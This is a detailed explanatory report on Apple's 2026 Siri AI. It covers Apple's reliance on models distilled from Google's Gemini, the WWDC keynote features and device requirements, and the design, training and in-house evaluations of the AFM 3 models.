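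The evidence therefore best supports the view that four of the models were distilled from Gemini. Whether the fifth was is an open question, and there is no sign that Apple runs the ordinary Gemini anywhere. Several published accounts conflict with this. Willison, a developer and blogger, wrote of "Private Cloud Compute Gemini models" running in Google Cloud, which could describe Cloud Pro at most. The Next Web reported that Siri runs on a custom Gemini model, and The Decoder wrote that "Apple Foundation Models" was Apple's internal name for Google's models. Subramanya's account contradicts both publications for most of the models.

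iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini* errs in the other direction. It describes the models as "built entirely independently of Gemini or any other models", which neither the joint statement nor Subramanya's talk allows. A misquotation has also made the evidence look tidier than it is. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* attributes to Subramanya the words "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", but that was MacRumors' interpretation of what he had said.

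### What Google gets, and what it does not

The product does not carry Google's name. Google is reportedly paid under the agreement, and it also gets work for its cloud business, which supplied chips for training and now houses the servers for Cloud Pro.

According to Apple, Google does not get users' data either. Federighi told journalists that requests are never stored and that nobody, including Apple, can access them. Questions about current events go through an in-house Apple service, according to *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (Welch, 2026), so Google does not receive them as searches. Apple also wrote that it does not train its models on users' personal data or interactions. Requests to the four models on Apple's own hardware have no obvious route to Google. Requests to Cloud Pro do enter Google's buildings, where Apple's promise depends on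 the technical design of Private Cloud Compute.

### Dependence on a rival

Google makes Android, the iPhone's only large competitor. Joux (2026), in *Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone*, calls Apple's bet risky because Gemini is now on every smartphone, whether it runs Android or iOS. The risk to Apple's supply of good models is more serious than the risk to its relationship with customers, because an iPhone owner who uses Siri AI does not open a Google account, see Google's brand or give Google a record of their requests.

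Apple may save substantial sums by not building a frontier-model business, but it now depends on Google for some of its most important AI capabilities, according to Axios' *Tim Cook's legacy hinges on Apple's AI bet* (2026). The reported fee of $1 billion a year is small for Apple. It comes to $250 million a quarter, or about 1.2% of the $20.8 billion that Apple's quarterly operating expenses could reach, according to Rijo's *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (2026). Apple also has to pay for the servers that answer Siri AI's requests, a cost that Rijo reports it now counts against its services business.

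Distillation makes it easier for Apple to leave the agreement. Apple has the finished student models, and those on people's phones should keep working after the agreement ends, unless the contract forbids it. Apple could also use another company's model as the next teacher. Cook told analysts in January that Apple would "independently continue to do some of our own stuff". In November 2025, Gurman had reported that managers did not want to rely on Gemini long term and that Apple's models team was working on a server model with 1 trillion parameters, which it hoped to have ready as early as 2026.

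But all five models that Apple announced in June came out of the work with Google. The models team had lost its leader and other researchers by the time of Gurman's report, and The Information's account in March didn't make the team's current goals clear. Subramanya, who now runs the team's work, spent 16 years at Google and became head of engineering for the Gemini assistant, according to Fortune (2025). That experience puts him in a good position to make full use of Google's technology and perhaps also to replace it.

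Until Apple can match Gemini, it will need a strong teacher model to train each new generation of its own models, and those trained in 2026 will soon be outdated. Google could ask for more money at renewal or keep its best models for Android. Apple could then go back to Anthropic or OpenAI, as it did in 2025, but it would have less time to negotiate because it would have a working Siri to maintain.

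## 8 June 2026: what Apple announced, and Tim Cook's last developer keynote

Apple showed the first results of its work with Google on 8 June 2026, in the keynote that opened WWDC. The audience at its Cupertino headquarters watched a recorded video of about 75 minutes. Apple first presented faster app launches, corrections to its 2025 redesign and new parental controls. AI came up only after almost half an hour, according to MacRumors' *WWDC 2026 Apple Event Live Keynote Coverage* (2026).

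The Siri segment began with an admission: "We know there are times when you expect more from Siri." Rockwell then unveiled Siri AI, which Apple called "an entirely new version of Siri" in its press release.

Tom's Guide's *Apple just completely rebuilt Siri AI* and Herald Business' *Biggest Siri overhaul since 2011 launch* both called the update the biggest since Siri's debut in 2011. Apple did not make that comparison in its three main press releases that day, and MacRumors logged nothing like it during the keynote. The comparison is reasonable, because Siri's basic design had changed so little before then.

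### The Siri app

The most visible new feature is an app that stores past conversations. iCloud, Apple's online storage service, copies them to the user's other devices, so someone can start a conversation on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone. Users can also type to Siri in the app and attach images or documents.

According to Engadget's *Siri AI first look*, whose reporter saw demonstrations that day, the app saves only the exchanges that Apple's software decides a user might want to see again, so requests such as "set a timer for 5 minutes" leave no entry. Each saved conversation appears as a card with a title, such as "San Francisco Parks for Kids", and sometimes a picture.

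The app looks a lot like ChatGPT's, which was slightly awkward for Federighi. A year earlier he had told Tom's Guide that Apple was not building a chatbot and did not want to send users into "some chat experience". At a session for journalists after the 2026 keynote, he said that Apple still saw Siri as "not a separate chatbot" but a conversational tool inside the system, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI*. He said Apple had debated how people should return to an earlier chat and decided that an app on the home screen was the most natural way. That explains the app's chat history but not its text field for starting new conversations, which makes it a chatbot in the ordinary sense. Federighi's distinction makes more sense as a description of how Apple expects people to use Siri most of the time.

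Rockwell gave a live example at the same session. He asked what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, and Siri AI gathered the answers from separate text messages. He then asked which drinks would go with the food. To answer, Siri AI had to use the list of dishes from the first question and search the web for pairings. When Rockwell swiped down to enlarge the answer, the conversation opened in the Siri app.

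Users can also talk to ChatGPT in the app. Siri AI is the default, but users can press and hold the text field and then tap "Ask…" to choose between the two. Mendes (2026) tried a test version and described this in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*. Under the 2024 arrangement, Siri could offer to pass a question to ChatGPT, but in the new app users can choose ChatGPT from the start.

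### How to call it up, and what else it does

Apple put Siri AI in many places besides the app. On most devices it shares a search bar with Spotlight, the system's search tool, so the user can type either a file name or a question into the same field.

| Device | Ways to start a request | Ways to ask about something visible |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | "Hey Siri", the side button, or a swipe down from the top centre of the screen | Siri mode in the Camera app |
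| iPad | Spotlight, or "Ask Siri" in the menu that a long press opens | Take a screenshot, then tap or circle an item |
| Mac | Spotlight, or "Ask Siri" in the control-click menu | Command-Shift-Space for the whole screen, Command-Shift-6 for a selected part |
| Apple Watch | From the wrist, or through a suggestion to continue a recent conversation | None announced |
| Vision Pro | Look at a floating 3D figure of Siri and speak | Look at an app window or a physical object |

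Siri AI also works through AirPods and CarPlay, Apple's system for car displays. On the Mac, the menu can be used on several files at once. In the keynote, a presenter selected three files and asked Siri AI to compare them and pick the best.

Siri mode sits next to the photo and video modes in the Camera app. The user points the phone at something and taps the shutter button, and Siri AI responds to what is in view. For example, it can estimate the nutritional content of a plate of food. It can also read a restaurant bill and help split it among friends, but only in the United States, because the payments go through Apple Cash. IDC's *WWDC 2026* (2026), a commentary by the market research firm's analysts, adds that Siri AI can copy a phone number and address from a business card into the user's contacts.

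Siri AI can draft or edit text based on the user's description of what they want. In Mail and Messages, it can imitate how the user normally writes to a particular person. If someone usually sends their manager short bullet points, it drafts the next email the same way. The software also corrects spelling and grammar as the user types, including in most other companies' apps.

The new voices sound more expressive, and users can adjust their expressiveness and pace. The voices and more accurate dictation, which adds punctuation and formatting as the user speaks, both require a device that can run Apple's most powerful on-device model.

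### Where the web answers come from

Siri AI can answer questions about almost any topic with up-to-date information from the web. Apple gave two examples, the date of the next solar eclipse and a musician's next concert in town. A language model could well answer the first from its training data, which includes many lists of eclipse dates published decades ahead, but it would need the web to find a concert announced last week.

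Siri AI gets this information from what Apple calls its World Knowledge Service. According to MacRumors' *LLM Siri With 'World Knowledge' Search Feature Coming in Early 2026* (2025), Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Apple was planning such a system under the internal name World Knowledge Answers, which some executives called an "answer engine". Apple uses its own web crawler, Applebot, which visits pages and copies their contents, instead of Google Search.

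Apple revised its support page about Applebot on the day of the keynote. Search Engine Journal quotes the new wording, which says that Apple may use the copied pages to give its models "additional context and up-to-date content" when they generate answers. Taken together with Apple's privacy notice, *Search & Privacy*, the page describes a form of retrieval:

1. Applebot visits public web pages in advance.
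2. When a request needs current information, the device sends some information to Apple, which says it does not associate this with the user.
3. Apple's service supplies relevant material from the web to the model.
4. The model writes an answer, which "may include links to sources".

Links are not guaranteed in the last step. Without one, the user has no quick way to tell whether a concert date comes from the venue's own site or an outdated listing. Apple has said little about when an answer includes links or how the service chooses between pages that disagree.

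Apple also added to the support page that it may use pages copied by Applebot to help train its foundation models, according to PPC Land. A publisher's article could therefore help Siri AI both as training material and as the source of an answer, and a reader satisfied with the answer may never visit the publisher's site.

Engadget's reporter asked Siri AI a question Apple had not prepared: how to get from Portland, Maine, to Acadia National Park without driving. Siri AI recommended the bus, estimated four to six hours, listed routes and connections, and mentioned a free shuttle on the island. The answer matched what the reporter had found in hours of earlier research, but they would still rather check the facts on the original websites. One good answer doesn't show how often Siri AI gets such questions right.

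### Which devices can run it

iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later, the same models as iOS 26. Siri AI needs a much newer phone, and the best version of it needs a newer one still. The table gives the requirements as Apple published them on 8 June.

| | Siri AI | Most powerful on-device model |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, and all iPhone 16 models or later | iPhone Air, 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max |
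| iPad | iPad mini (A17 Pro), and models with an M1 chip or later | M4 or later with at least 12 GB of memory |
| Mac | MacBook Neo (A18 Pro), and models with M1 or later | M3 or later with at least 12 GB of memory |
| Vision Pro | All models | M5 model |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, and SE 3, with an Apple Intelligence iPhone nearby | None |

The standard iPhone 15, less than three years old at the announcement, gets iOS 27 but not Siri AI. Tom's Guide blurred this difference by introducing Siri AI and then writing that "the update goes all the way back to iPhone 11", which is true only of iOS 27.

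Owners of the iPhone 16 Pro may have been more annoyed. Apple had marketed that phone with a campaign about Apple Intelligence. The phone can run Siri AI, but not the most powerful on-device model or the features that depend on it. One commenter on MacRumors' log called this "absolutely ridiculous". The standard iPhone 17, which had been on sale for less than a year, is also missing from the right-hand column.

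IDC's analysts saw a commercial benefit for Apple, since the best AI features give people a reason to buy a newer device.

Developers could install test versions of the new systems the same day, but had to join a waiting list for Siri AI. Apple promised the public a beta later in the year, first in English. It would not initially be available in China or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Siri AI would be free, with daily limits on some uses. In a separate release on Apple Intelligence more broadly, Apple (2026) wrote that most subscriptions to iCloud+, its paid storage plan, would raise such limits.

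### Cook's farewell

The keynote was Tim Cook's last as chief executive. Apple had announced in April that Cook would hand over to John Ternus, the head of hardware engineering, on 1 September 2026 and become executive chairman. Ternus, a mechanical engineer by training, had worked at Apple for 25 years and had overseen the engineering of the iPad, AirPods and recent iPhones.

Cook opened and closed the video but did not present any products. AppleInsider published the full text of the closing remarks, in which Cook thanked developers, called the job "the honor of a lifetime" and said that "the best is still ahead". The applause in the hall lasted nearly a minute, according to an attendee's account in Huxiu's *库克离场后苹果AI权力重组，WWDC26发布自研模型与隐私架构* (2026), a Chinese report on the conference.

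*Keynote zur WWDC 2026*, a review on the German site MacTechNews, said the whole presentation had changed for the better. It summed up Apple's message as "we have learned from a few things" and noted how often the company spoke of correcting mistakes and listening to feedback. The video was also livelier, with presenters walking outdoors and speaking more naturally.

### Apple's criticism of its rivals

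Federighi made two criticisms of the rest of the industry in the keynote video and returned to the subject in an interview that week.

The first was about motives. He said some companies "appear to be racing forward" and pursuing "AI for the sake of AI, without clear regard for the people" it is meant to serve. In the second, quoted in *Apple debuts Siri AI at WWDC* (Nolan, 2026), he said that many AI providers talk about privacy but that "by default, most of them retain your personal interactions", which leaves users to protect themselves.

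Federighi did not name any companies. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward' Without Regard* (2026) took his remarks to refer mainly to OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all released AI products very quickly over the previous two years.

In an interview with Laurie Segall for the podcast Mostly Human, Federighi said that many existing chatbots were "really focused on engagement" and on sycophancy, or flattering users to keep them talking. He said they might encourage people to reveal things about themselves and then build a connection on that. Asked whether Siri AI could play a boyfriend or girlfriend, he said Siri was "100 percent not into that", according to MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2026). Joswiak added in the same interview that "we don't do AI for AI's sake". At the session for journalists, Rockwell raised advertising, which other chatbot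 makers were exploring. He promised that if Siri noticed that users liked Thai food, Apple would not use that to show them an ad for it.

Apple can be criticised in turn for needing one of these racing companies to finish its own product. It described its "deep collaboration with Google" only a minute or so after the keynote remark about racing forward. MacRumors found some irony in the criticism after Apple's two years of trouble with Siri, and its readers were blunter. One wrote that Apple would not have Gemini if others had not raced ahead. Another objected to presenting a failed launch as caution, and thought Apple should ship a complete product before criticising anyone.

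Apple uses its rivals' work for more than language models. Images generated by its new software carry a hidden watermark from Google's SynthID, and the Siri app gives users direct access to ChatGPT. This doesn't refute Federighi's point about engagement, since a company can use Gemini's outputs to train a model that behaves quite differently from Google's chatbot. But Apple's use of Google's work makes it hard to accuse Google in particular of pursuing AI for its own sake.

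The privacy criticism is easier to check, and Apple's own record has flaws. In the notice *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, which was still online in July, Apple says that it stores transcripts of people's interactions with Siri by default and may review some of them. It does not link them to the user's Apple account, which is a real protection. The notice probably describes the older Siri, though. How Siri AI compares with rivals on privacy depends on whether Private Cloud Compute works as Apple describes.

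### The first reactions

Apple's shares rose about 2% at the open that Monday, then fell during the keynote. Michigan Public's *Hey, Siri* (2026), an NPR report, gave the fall after the news as close to 2%. Huxiu later reported a decline of more than 5% after the conference and attributed investors' caution to the beta label, the limited connection to other companies' apps and the unresolved regulatory problems. The shares had been near record levels before WWDC, partly because of the January agreement with Google, so their price probably already reflected much of the good news.

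Expectations were also very high. Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management had called the 2026 WWDC the most important in the conference's 43 years. Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum Group, called the result "ticking a box, but still uninspiring" and suggested that this was why the shares fell. He said that after the delays, Apple had not given people enough reason to trust it this time. But he thought investors might like that Apple was "just paying rent to Google" while other companies spent heavily on their own AI.

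Ben Bajarin of the consultancy Creative Strategies was more positive. He called it a pretty big upgrade, though from a low starting point, and wanted to see how it worked in practice. IDC's analysts wrote four days later that the features were not groundbreaking but that the keynote had created confidence. They expected many of the more advanced features to arrive in later updates to iOS 27.

Journalists who saw Siri AI at Apple Park were on the whole more impressed than the investors. In TechRadar's *I tried Siri AI on the iPhone, Mac, and iPad*, Lance Ulanoff described "live and potentially unpredictable demos" and concluded that Apple was finally delivering on its 2024 promises. Tom's Guide's *I saw the new Siri AI in action at WWDC* describes a demonstration in which an Apple employee asked which podcast their sister had recently recommended. Siri AI found the answer in a text message,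 and the user could then say "Play it". This is almost exactly the first example Apple gave in 2024.

Reporters disagreed about Siri AI's speed. Engadget's reporter rarely waited more than a second for a reply, while Tom's Guide found that it could be slow with some tasks. MacRumors noticed long pauses even in the keynote video, where Apple could have cut them. Tom's Guide also thought the camera features weren't as good as Gemini Live, Google's assistant for talking about what the phone's camera shows.

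The demonstrations were better evidence than the 2024 video, because reporters could watch the software respond in front of them and occasionally ask their own questions. But Apple's staff chose the devices, the messages stored on them and most of the questions.

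## The models behind Siri AI: design, training and Apple's own tests

Apple's work with Google produced five models, the third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM 3). In its research post of 8 June, Apple described two that run on the user's device and three on servers.

### The five models

| Model | Where it runs | Parameters | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | The device | 3 billion, all active | Text and image tasks |
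| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Newer devices only | 20 billion, 1 to 4 billion active | Text, images and speech, including the new voices and dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Undisclosed | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple chips | Undisclosed | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Undisclosed | Complex reasoning and "agentic tool use" |

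"Agentic tool use" means the model issues a series of commands to other software and uses each result to choose the next one. Some requests Apple showed in 2024 need this, such as finding Saturday's barbecue photos and sending them to Malia.

A single request can involve more than one model. On an iPhone 17 Pro, for example, AFM 3 Cloud could write an answer and Core Advanced could read it aloud.

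AFM 3 Core is a conventional (dense) model about the same size as its 2025 predecessor, which Apple (2025) described in a technical report. A language model stores some of its calculations for each token in a cache and reuses them to produce later tokens, so the cache grows with the text. In the 2025 model, the last 37.5% of the layers reused the earlier layers' cache instead of adding their own, which made the cache 37.5% smaller and shortened the wait for the first token by about as much. Apple has not said whether AFM 3 Core kept the shared cache.

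### How a 20-billion-parameter model runs on a phone

Core Advanced, the most unusual of the five, is a **sparse model**, which uses only part of its parameters for each request.

Like nearly all language models, it is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to the other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. In a common kind of sparse model, the **mixture of experts**, engineers divide the feed-forward parts into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because all the experts must stay in memory in case the router picks them for the next token.

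Apple wanted to save memory too. Core Advanced works like this:

1. The phone keeps the full model in flash storage, where it also keeps apps and photos. Flash has far more room than working memory but is much slower to read.
2. When a prompt arrives, a small dense part of the model processes it and selects a set of experts.
3. The software copies any selected experts that are missing from working memory and combines them with a large group of shared experts, which are always active. Together they form an ordinary dense model of 1 to 4 billion parameters.
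4. This smaller model produces the answer. At intervals, the software repeats the selection and swaps some of the experts.

Apple fixes the number of active parameters in advance for each use. In its tests of voices and dictation, Core Advanced ran with 1 billion active parameters. When a harder task follows an easy one, the phone can keep what it has already loaded and add more experts.

The example below again assumes 4 bits per parameter and a read speed of 60 GB a second from working memory, and now also assumes 3 GB a second from flash. Reading the 1.5 GB for 3 billion active parameters then takes 0.025 seconds from memory and 0.5 seconds from flash. The table shows the time to generate a 100-token answer, excluding prompt processing.

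| Method, with 3 billion active parameters | Memory for parameters | Time for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole model in memory | 10 GB | 2.5 seconds |
| Read all active parameters from flash for every token | 1.5 GB | about 53 seconds |
| Replace a third of them from flash for every token | 1.5 GB | about 20 seconds |
| Load them once per prompt | 1.5 GB | 3 seconds |
| Load them once, then replace a third every 32 tokens | 1.5 GB | 3.5 seconds |

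The second and third rows show that an ordinary mixture of experts would be too slow to run from flash. Even if two-thirds of the parameters stayed in place, the user would wait 20 seconds for a short paragraph. Choosing experts once per prompt removes nearly all of that delay, and changing them occasionally adds only half a second.

Apple requires at least 12 GB of memory for Core Advanced on iPads and Macs, and MacStories notes that the phones that run it also have 12 GB. A conventional model of this size would leave 2 GB on such a phone for iOS and every open app. Core Advanced needs about 2 GB for its 4 billion active parameters, plus space for the cache, the models that check requests for safety, and the part that selects experts. An 8 GB phone could probably hold all this, but it would have to close other apps more often. Apple has not explained the limit, and memory can't be the only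 factor, since a Mac with an M2 chip and 16 GB does not qualify. Chip speed may also matter.

Simon (2026) measured the released version on a MacBook Pro in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, using the system's monitoring tools and without opening Apple's files. The experts occupy 4.95 GB of flash, or about 2 bits per parameter, half the figure used in the illustration. Two seconds after a long request, Core Advanced and its safety models used a little over 2 GB of memory, about a third of it for the safety models. An open model of the same class, built in the usual way, used about 16 GB. The Mac switched experts about every 32 tokens.

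If the phone version is as compact, a 12 GB iPhone could just about hold the whole model. The main advantage of using flash may then be leaving memory free for other apps. Simon also found that the model used about a third as much energy as the best open model in the test on the same 20 maths problems.

### Instruction-Following Pruning

Pruning means removing the parts of a trained network that matter least. Engineers usually do this once and ship the smaller network, so it uses the same parts to translate a menu as to solve an equation. In *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried choosing which parts to use for each prompt. Most of the researchers worked at Apple, which bases Core Advanced on this technique.

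A simple feed-forward part calculates

F(X) = σ(XW₁)W₂

where X is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of parameters, and σ is a fixed function applied to each number. Between the two tables there is a row of intermediate values, or units. To prune the network, the software multiplies each unit by an entry of a mask m:

F(X, m) = (σ(XW₁) ⊙ m)W₂

The symbol ⊙ means unit-by-unit multiplication. If a unit's mask entry is 0, its column in W₁ and its row in W₂ have no effect on the result, so the device doesn't need to load them. In the paper's 9-billion-parameter model, each layer has 24,576 units, and the mask keeps 6,656 of them. That leaves about 3 billion active parameters in total.

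A second, much smaller language model with 302 million parameters produces the masks. It processes the prompt once, and a small network turns the result into a score for every unit in every layer. The software keeps the units with the highest scores.

It is difficult to train a model to make a strict choice between keeping and dropping a unit, because a slight change in a unit's score usually doesn't change the choice. Hou and colleagues therefore let the mask take values between 0 and 1 during training, so the training algorithm could adjust the scores gradually. They trained both models together in two stages. First they cut ordinary text into chunks and used each chunk to choose the units for predicting the next one. Then they trained on several million instructions with answers. When they skipped the first stage in a test, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 50.9 instead of 61.3 on GSM8K,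 a set of school maths problems.

The next table compares the pruned 9-billion-parameter model with two ordinary ones. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Dense, 3 billion | 9 billion, with 3 billion active | Dense, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, average of three tests | 34.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| MATH, competition problems | 31.8 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
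| MMLU, knowledge in many subjects | 61.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Planning the use of software tools | 25.2 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
| Carrying out tool commands | 74.8 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | 27.3 | 31.3 | 38.6 |
| WinoGrande, resolving ambiguous words | 69.8 | 67.0 | 74.3 |

The pruned model closed most of the gap between the small model and the large one in coding, competition maths and tool planning. If anything, the comparison favours the small dense model, which trained on 9 trillion tokens while the others trained on 5 trillion. The gain was smaller on open-ended requests, and the pruned model did worse than the small one on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word such as "it" refers to. This ability also matters for an assistant.

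The jump in tool planning looks very promising for Siri AI, but it may not be stable. When Hou and colleagues pruned a 12-billion-parameter model to the same active size, the planning score fell from 45.4 to 37.5. The larger model did slightly better at coding and slightly worse at school maths. These results give only modest support for going up to 20 billion parameters, and Apple may have needed other changes to make that worthwhile.

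The speed tests ran on Nvidia graphics chips, with a prompt of 4,000 tokens and four answers of 100 tokens each. The dense 9-billion-parameter model took 0.85 seconds to produce the first token and 7.2 seconds to generate the rest. The pruned model took 0.47 and 5.6 seconds. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.7 billion active parameters took 28.4 seconds to generate the rest, because it had to read different experts for each token. Selecting and loading the pruned model's parameters took 0.11 seconds on the Nvidia chips, but loading them from a phone's flash storage would probably take longer.

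They also found that prompts on different subjects activated very similar units in the first layer and increasingly different ones in higher layers. Maths and physics questions shared many units, while history and law questions used others. If many of the same units are selected for every prompt, it makes sense to keep them permanently in memory, as Apple's final design does with the shared experts.

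In training, Hou and colleagues used only the first message of a conversation to select units, and they kept the selection fixed while the model wrote its answer. A Siri AI conversation can begin with booking a hotel and end with splitting the bill, so a selection made for the first question may suit the last one poorly. Core Advanced can adapt to such changes because it reselects experts periodically.

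### The server models

AFM 3 Cloud uses a mixture of experts that picks experts for each token, which would be too slow on a phone. A server can keep all the experts in memory and use each one it reads to process many users' requests.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers usually split every layer over several of them. The main difficulty is communication, because the chips have to exchange results twice per layer and wait for each other each time. In 2025, Apple introduced a design called Parallel-Track Mixture of Experts to reduce these waits. It divides the model into several narrower stacks of layers, called tracks, which work side by side and exchange results only after a block of layers.

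For a model with L layers, grouped in blocks of D layers, the number of exchanges falls from 2L to L/D. A model with 48 layers would normally need 96 exchanges, but with blocks of four layers it needs 12, which is 87.5% fewer. Every second layer contains experts, and each expert belongs to a single track, so choosing an expert adds no traffic between tracks.

The tracks share information less often than the parts of an ordinary model, which could in principle make the answers worse. Apple wrote in the 2025 report that the design did not compromise quality.

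Apple also limited how much earlier text most layers can use. In the 2025 model, three out of every four layers relate a token only to text within a window of 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words, and the fourth can use the whole text. This saves a lot of cache memory on long inputs, but only a quarter of the layers can directly connect a question with a detail much earlier in the text.

Apple says the changes it made for AFM 3 Cloud keep training stable and help the model reason over its input and recall details from it accurately. Siri AI needs accurate recall when it must find one confirmation number in several emails. Apple has not described the changes or published a test of recall.

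The image model works with images of different shapes and resolutions. Apple adds small trained components, called adapters, for particular jobs such as changing the apparent camera position in a photo.

### Training

The training data came from public information, material Apple licensed or bought, open datasets, dedicated studies, and text or images that other models generated. Publishers can opt out. For the 2025 models, Applebot collected hundreds of billions of pages.

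Apple used 8,192 of Google's TPU chips and 13.4 trillion tokens for the initial training of its 2025 server model. Apple wrote that it "significantly scaled" this stage for AFM 3, again on TPUs, but gave no new figures.

The 2025 report also shows that Apple was already distilling its own models before the agreement with Google. Engineers turned a version of the small on-device model into a larger one with 64 experts and used that as the teacher for the last tenth of the small model's training. Creating the teacher this way cut the cost of training it by 90%.

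After the initial training, the models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good responses, and several stages of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and software scores them. The main method in the 2025 report compares each score with the average of the others. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the first is 0.53 above the average of the other three, so the algorithm makes the model more likely to produce it. The last is 0.53 below the average of the other three, so it becomes less likely.

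For maths, the software could score an answer by checking the result. For most other prompts, Apple scored answers with a separate model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In a sample of this data, graders disagreed in 20 to 30% of cases, mostly on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure.

Apple also trained its models to use tools. In 2025, annotators typed requests into a test environment with working tools and databases, and a model tried to carry them out. If the model made a wrong tool call, the annotator could go back to that step, correct it and continue. This recorded both the successful sequence and the abandoned attempts. The tasks resemble what Siri AI has to do in a person's apps, though Apple has not said whether it used the same procedure for AFM 3.

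In the final step, Apple compressed the models with quantization-aware training. **Quantization** means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Two bits allow only four values, for example −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, so a parameter of 0.12 becomes 0.15. These rounding errors add up over billions of parameters, so engineers simulate the rounding during training to let the parameters adjust.

In 2025, compressing the on-device model from 16 bits to 2 lowered its MMLU score from 67.8 to 64.4. The server model, compressed to about 3.6 bits, lost less than a point. Apple has not published the number of bits for any AFM 3 model, or its scores before and after compression.

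### Apple's tests

In its main tests, Apple had in-house graders compare the new and old models' answers to the same prompts. They judged how well each answer followed the instructions, whether it was truthful and how it was presented. For images, they also judged whether the model had understood the picture.

The table gives Apple's percentages. The last two columns are calculated from them, except for AFM 3 Core's image result, for which Apple published only the share of decided cases.

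| Model and task | New preferred | Old preferred | Undecided | New model's share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66% |
| AFM 3 Core, images | – | – | – | over 61% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 80% |
| Core Advanced, dictation overall | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% | 72% |

The undecided cases are presumably ties, which Apple counted separately in 2025. A tie can mean that both answers were good or that both were poor. For images, graders saw no clear difference between AFM 3 Cloud and its predecessor on more than half of the prompts, and a reader can't tell whether the old model was already doing well on those.

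Apple left undecided cases out of AFM 3 Core's 61% result for images but included them in its 45.6% result for text, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Without the undecided cases, the text result is 66%. The old model gave the better text answer on nearly a quarter of the prompts, so users of older phones can expect a moderate improvement overall, with some worse answers.

AFM 3 Cloud improved far more. Apple reported a similar lead in all four groups of languages it tested. When graders scored each answer on its own, overall satisfaction rose by about 36% and instruction following by 21%. These are relative increases, and Apple did not give the starting levels, so a 36% rise could mean going from 50% to 68% or from 70% to 95%.

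Cloud Pro raised satisfaction by roughly another 10% for text and 14% for images, compared with AFM 3 Cloud. In maths the gain was 14%. These gains are fairly small for a model that needs different chips in another company's data centres. But Apple built Cloud Pro mainly for complex reasoning and multi-step work with tools, and the maths figure is the only result it published for either.

Listeners rated the voices on a five-point scale, giving Core Advanced 4.15 and Apple's existing system 3.87. For casual language, such as a text message read aloud, the scores were 4.24 and 3.82. Apple considers a difference of 0.1 highly noticeable, so both gains are large by that measure.

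Graders preferred Core Advanced's dictation on all seven points they compared, including punctuation, layout, capturing the speaker's meaning and handling hesitations such as "um". Apple did not publish how often the new dictation gets a word wrong.

Apple did not say how many prompts or graders it used, but chance is unlikely to explain the main results. Even with only 100 prompts, random variation would typically change AFM 3 Core's 22-percentage-point lead by no more than about 16 points. It is harder to rule out that Apple's own graders preferred a familiar style of answer.

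### How strong was the old model?

In June, Apple compared its models only with its own earlier systems. If the 2025 models were weak, a large lead over them is little evidence of how Siri AI compares with ChatGPT or Gemini.

Apple did compare those with outside models at the time. MGSM, in the last column, consists of school maths problems in several languages.

| Model in the 2025 tests | MMLU | MGSM |
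|---|---|---|
| Apple, on the device | 67.9 | 74.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B (Alibaba), a slightly larger model | 75.1 | 83.0 |
| Apple, server | 80.2 | 87.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta), of comparable size | 84.9 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 90.3 |

The server model performed worse than GPT-4o, which was already more than a year old. Apple's human graders also rated the server model below GPT-4o, although they preferred it to Llama 4 Scout on text.

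*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an independent analysis, found that the server model scored noticeably below Apple's published figures when given five solved examples before each question. When the researchers gave no examples but asked for step-by-step reasoning, its scores were close to Apple's. They suspected that differences in setup explained most of the discrepancy. The gap between the server model and the leading models was larger than this discrepancy, and it was larger again on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test.

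AFM 3 Cloud's 64.7 to 8.7 result therefore shows a big improvement over a model that was well behind the best of its time. That improvement may have brought Apple level with its competitors or still left it some way behind, and these tests don't show which.

*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Core Advanced beat the previous generation in Apple's preference tests, but the published results cover only voices and dictation, both with 1 billion active parameters. Apple released no figures for the model's text or image answers, where the larger active sizes should matter most.

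Simon's measurements fill a small part of this gap. Core Advanced finished last of four models on the 20 maths problems. Twenty problems are too few for a firm ranking, but the result fits Apple's advice to developers to avoid using the on-device model for basic maths, code and logical reasoning. Maths and coding were among the strongest results in the pruning paper, but those gains over a small model evidently did not make Core Advanced dependable at either. A phone assistant can send hard maths questions to a server, and Apple recommends the on-device model mostly for tasks such as summarising, classifying and rewriting text.

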